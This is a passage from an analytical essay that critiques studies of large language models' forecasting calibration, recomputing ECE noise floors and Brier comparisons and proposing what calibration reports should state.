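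Finally, a model may have seen the outcome in training, which lets it give correct forecasts close to 0 or 1 and makes the ends of its curve look well calibrated. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) treats questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as unseen, but lists later training cutoffs for three of its four Claude models, the latest in January 2026. The fourth, Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 but had the best Brier score on these questions, so there is no sign that leaked outcomes helped the others.

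Comparing scores before and after a cutoff doesn't reliably detect leakage either, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Opus 4.1's Brier score was 0.211 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on later ones. Qwen2.5-32B's score also improved, from 0.231 to 0.210, even though its training data ended before both periods, so the later questions were probably easier.

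News searches can also leak outcomes. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) filtered their search results by date but still found articles from after a question's creation date, which they removed. Lu collected the news for 130 of the 464 questions on the day each one opened, which rules out this kind of leak. The model o3 scored about the same on those questions as on the rest.

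### What the studies found

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) provides the most detailed calibration data, from five models tested on 300 Kalshi questions. The table compares it with the four other studies. The noise floors are calculated here from the sample sizes and, for Nel, from the bin counts.

| Study | Questions | Bins | Result for the models | Comparison | Noise floor of the ECE |
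|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | 300 | Ten, equal-width | ECE 0.120 to 0.395 | Superforecasters, ECE 0.03 to 0.05 on other questions | 0.058 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Dai and colleagues | 1,614 | 0.1 wide | ECE 0.104 to 0.164 | Human crowd, ECE 0.055 | At most 0.031 |
| Karkar and Chopra | 150, with 25 per topic | Number not fixed in the definition | ECE 0.09 to 0.49 by topic | None | About 0.14 with five bins, 0.20 with ten |
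| Li and colleagues | 3,000 | Not needed for the Brier score | Brier score 0.183 to 0.234 on later questions | Constant base rate, 0.216 | Does not apply |
| Lu | 464 | No counts per bin | Calibration plots | Experts' Brier scores | Needs the counts |

Dai and colleagues tested enough questions to show that the seven models were miscalibrated. Even the best, Claude Sonnet 4, had an ECE of 0.104, more than three times the highest noise floor possible with 1,614 independent questions. The reliability diagrams show overconfidence.

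The human crowd's 0.055 is harder to interpret. It is also above the limit of 0.031, but the limit would rise to 0.054 if the questions came in groups of three that always resolved together. The comparison with the models is also not quite fair. The models saw only the question, while the crowd data for Polymarket come from prices between a market's opening and closing, which can include news the models did not have.

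Dai and colleagues also tried to correct the forecasts, including with their own method, a small language model that reads the question and adjusts the forecast. For Claude Sonnet 4, this method lowered the ECE to 0.027, compared with 0.034 for Platt scaling and 0.038 for isotonic regression. These values are too close to the noise floor to show which method calibrates best.

In a second test, on 3,208 Kalshi questions, Qwen3-32B had an ECE of 0.097 before correction. Platt scaling raised it to 0.148 and isotonic regression to 0.141, while their method lowered it to 0.059. The noise floor is at most 0.022. The two standard methods probably failed because they had learned from questions that mostly resolved "no". In Nel's Kalshi sample, 40% resolved "yes".

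Karkar and Chopra's calibration figures for GPT-5 can't support their conclusion that forecasting ability depends strongly on the topic. GPT-5's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 for geopolitics to 0.26 for sports and averaged 0.19 over the six topics. With 25 questions per topic and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.20, and its ECE would vary between topics about as much as GPT-5's did.

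Some of their figures also point to a problem with the confidence numbers. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If every "yes" came with a probability above 50% and every "no" with one below it, the squared error would be at most 0.25 for a right answer and at most 1 for a wrong one. The Brier score, which is the average of these errors, could then be at most (22 × 0.25 + 3)/25, or 0.34. Some of the confidence numbers must therefore have meant something other than the probability of "yes".

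A Brier score can show miscalibration without bins. On Li and colleagues' later questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is 0.018 worse than the constant base rate. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can't be worse than the base rate on average, so the mean squared distance between this model's forecasts and the true frequencies must be at least about 0.018. The root-mean-square distance is therefore at least about 0.13, or 0.08 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. The Claude models beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033, but that alone doesn't show whether they are well calibrated.

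Lu describes GPT-4.1's calibration curve as close to the diagonal for forecasts up to about 0.7 and far below it after that. Readers can't check whether chance explains the drop without knowing how many forecasts are in that range. For 20 forecasts of 0.8, for example, a 95% consistency bar runs from 0.60 to 0.95.

The same study's comparison of o3 with experts mistakenly sets a median against an average. Lu concludes that experts are far better because their Brier score is 0.0225 and o3's is 0.1352. But the experts' figure is the square of 0.15, their error on the median question, while o3's is an average over questions. The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered. These were a subset of the questions o3 answered, so the two averages don't settle who was better, but they don't support the claim of a large lead.

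Far larger samples exist for crowds and markets. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. With a million independent questions, the noise floor for ten bins would be about 0.001, so at that sample size dependence between questions matters much more than their number.

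### Recomputing the result for Claude Opus 4.5

Nel gives the mean forecast, the event frequency and the number of forecasts in each bin, which is enough to recompute the published ECE and calculate the area and the noise floor. The "events off" column is the number of forecasts times the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the event frequency. The last column is how many events a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be off by on average, 0.80 × √(np(1 − p)) for n forecasts with mean p.

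| Bin | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Events | Gap | Events off | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 36 | 0.054 | 7 | +0.141 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 32 | 0.151 | 6 | +0.037 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 42 | 0.248 | 14 | +0.085 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 31 | 0.359 | 11 | −0.004 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 36 | 0.439 | 12 | −0.106 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34 | 0.566 | 12 | −0.213 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
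| 0.6–0.7 | 29 | 0.641 | 21 | +0.083 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 24 | 0.751 | 13 | −0.210 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 16 | 0.854 | 11 | −0.167 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.946 | 14 | −0.246 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Total | 300 | | 121 | | 36.0 | 17.4 |

The binned ECE is 36.0/300, or 0.120, as published. Its noise floor is 17.4/300, or 0.058. The ten absolute gaps add up to 1.292, so the absolute area is 0.1 × 1.292, or 0.129. The area's noise floor is 0.059, which is 0.1 times the sum of each entry in the last column divided by its bin's number of forecasts.

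For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with independent questions, the ECE would vary around its floor with a standard deviation of about 0.015. The observed ECE of 0.120 is about four standard deviations above the floor, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With five bins, the ECE falls to 0.103 and the floor to 0.041, and the evidence of miscalibration is equally strong. However, the ECE of 0.120 overstates the error somewhat. Correcting for bias reduces the estimated squared error to 0.0125 and its square root from 0.14 to 0.11.

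Dependence between questions weakens the evidence. Nel allows up to two questions from the same recurring series, and all 300 questions resolved within 46 days. In the extreme case where every question had a partner with the same forecast and outcome, the noise floor would be 0.082 and the observed ECE only about two standard deviations above it.

The floor also affects the comparison with people. Nel compares the model's ECE of 0.120 with 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these 300 forecasts would have an average ECE of 0.058. The superforecasters' figures must come from larger samples or different forecasts, so the difference partly reflects noise.

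### Confidence in "no" counted as a probability of "yes"

The other four results in Nel's study have a more serious problem. The prompt has the model predict "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that is 90% confident in "no" should therefore write 10, but it could easily write 90. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to 69 questions, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were above 0.5. On most questions, it evidently gave its confidence in its own answer. The published ECE compares those numbers with how often the events happened, so a correct and confident "no" counts as a large error.

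One check avoids the ambiguity. Folding the scale at 0.5 gives the confidence in the answer whichever way the model understood the prompt, as long as its answer was the outcome it considered likelier. Nel reports the average of this confidence and the share of right answers:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 0.5 or more | Mean confidence | Right answers | Difference in points | Published ECE |
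|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

The last four models were overconfident. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 9 to 16 points, while chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points. The published ECEs suggest a larger excess, of 28 to 40 points. GPT-5.2 has the highest published ECE but not the largest excess. The ECE of each model's confidence in its answers must be at least as large as the difference in the table, but calculating it would require the number of right answers at each level of confidence.

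The same mix-up undermines the finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate, because their Brier scores use the same numbers. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. The three models described as using enhanced or extended reasoning have the largest differences in the table, but the five models come from five companies and differ in too many other ways for us to identify the cause.

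Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have made the same mistake less often. At least 14 of its "no" answers came with a number of 0.5 or more. If those were the only ones, 12 of the 14 questions resolved "no", as the model had predicted. Reading the numbers as confidence in "no" could leave the ECE nearly unchanged or lower it to about 0.08, depending on which bins they were in, which only the individual answers would show. An ECE of about 0.08 would be weak evidence of miscalibration here.

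### What a report should state

A reader can check a calibration result if the report includes the following. The example uses figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which are assumed to be correct.

- The number of questions and of independent events. There were 300 questions, with at most two from each series, but the number of independent events is unknown.
- What the number means, when the model gave it and what information it had. A probability of "yes" and a confidence in the answer need separate curves.
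- The bin edges, the rule for forecasts on an edge, and the number of forecasts, mean forecast and event frequency in each bin.
- The weighting. The gaps average 0.129 when weighted by bin width and 0.120 when weighted by the number of forecasts.
- The joining rule, if the area comes from a drawn curve. Straight lines between the ten points enclose an area of only 0.098.
- The value with a second set of bins. Five equal-width bins give an ECE of 0.103 and an absolute area of 0.111.
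- The noise floor for each set of bins, here 0.058 for the ECE with ten bins and 0.041 with five.
- An interval, and what it describes. With ten bins, about 95% of perfectly calibrated records would have an ECE between 0.03 and 0.09 if the questions were independent. An interval for the forecaster's own error should come from resampling whole events and should allow for the upward bias of absolute gaps.
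- A proper score next to that of the constant base rate. The Brier score was 0.227, compared with 0.241 for a constant forecast of 40%.
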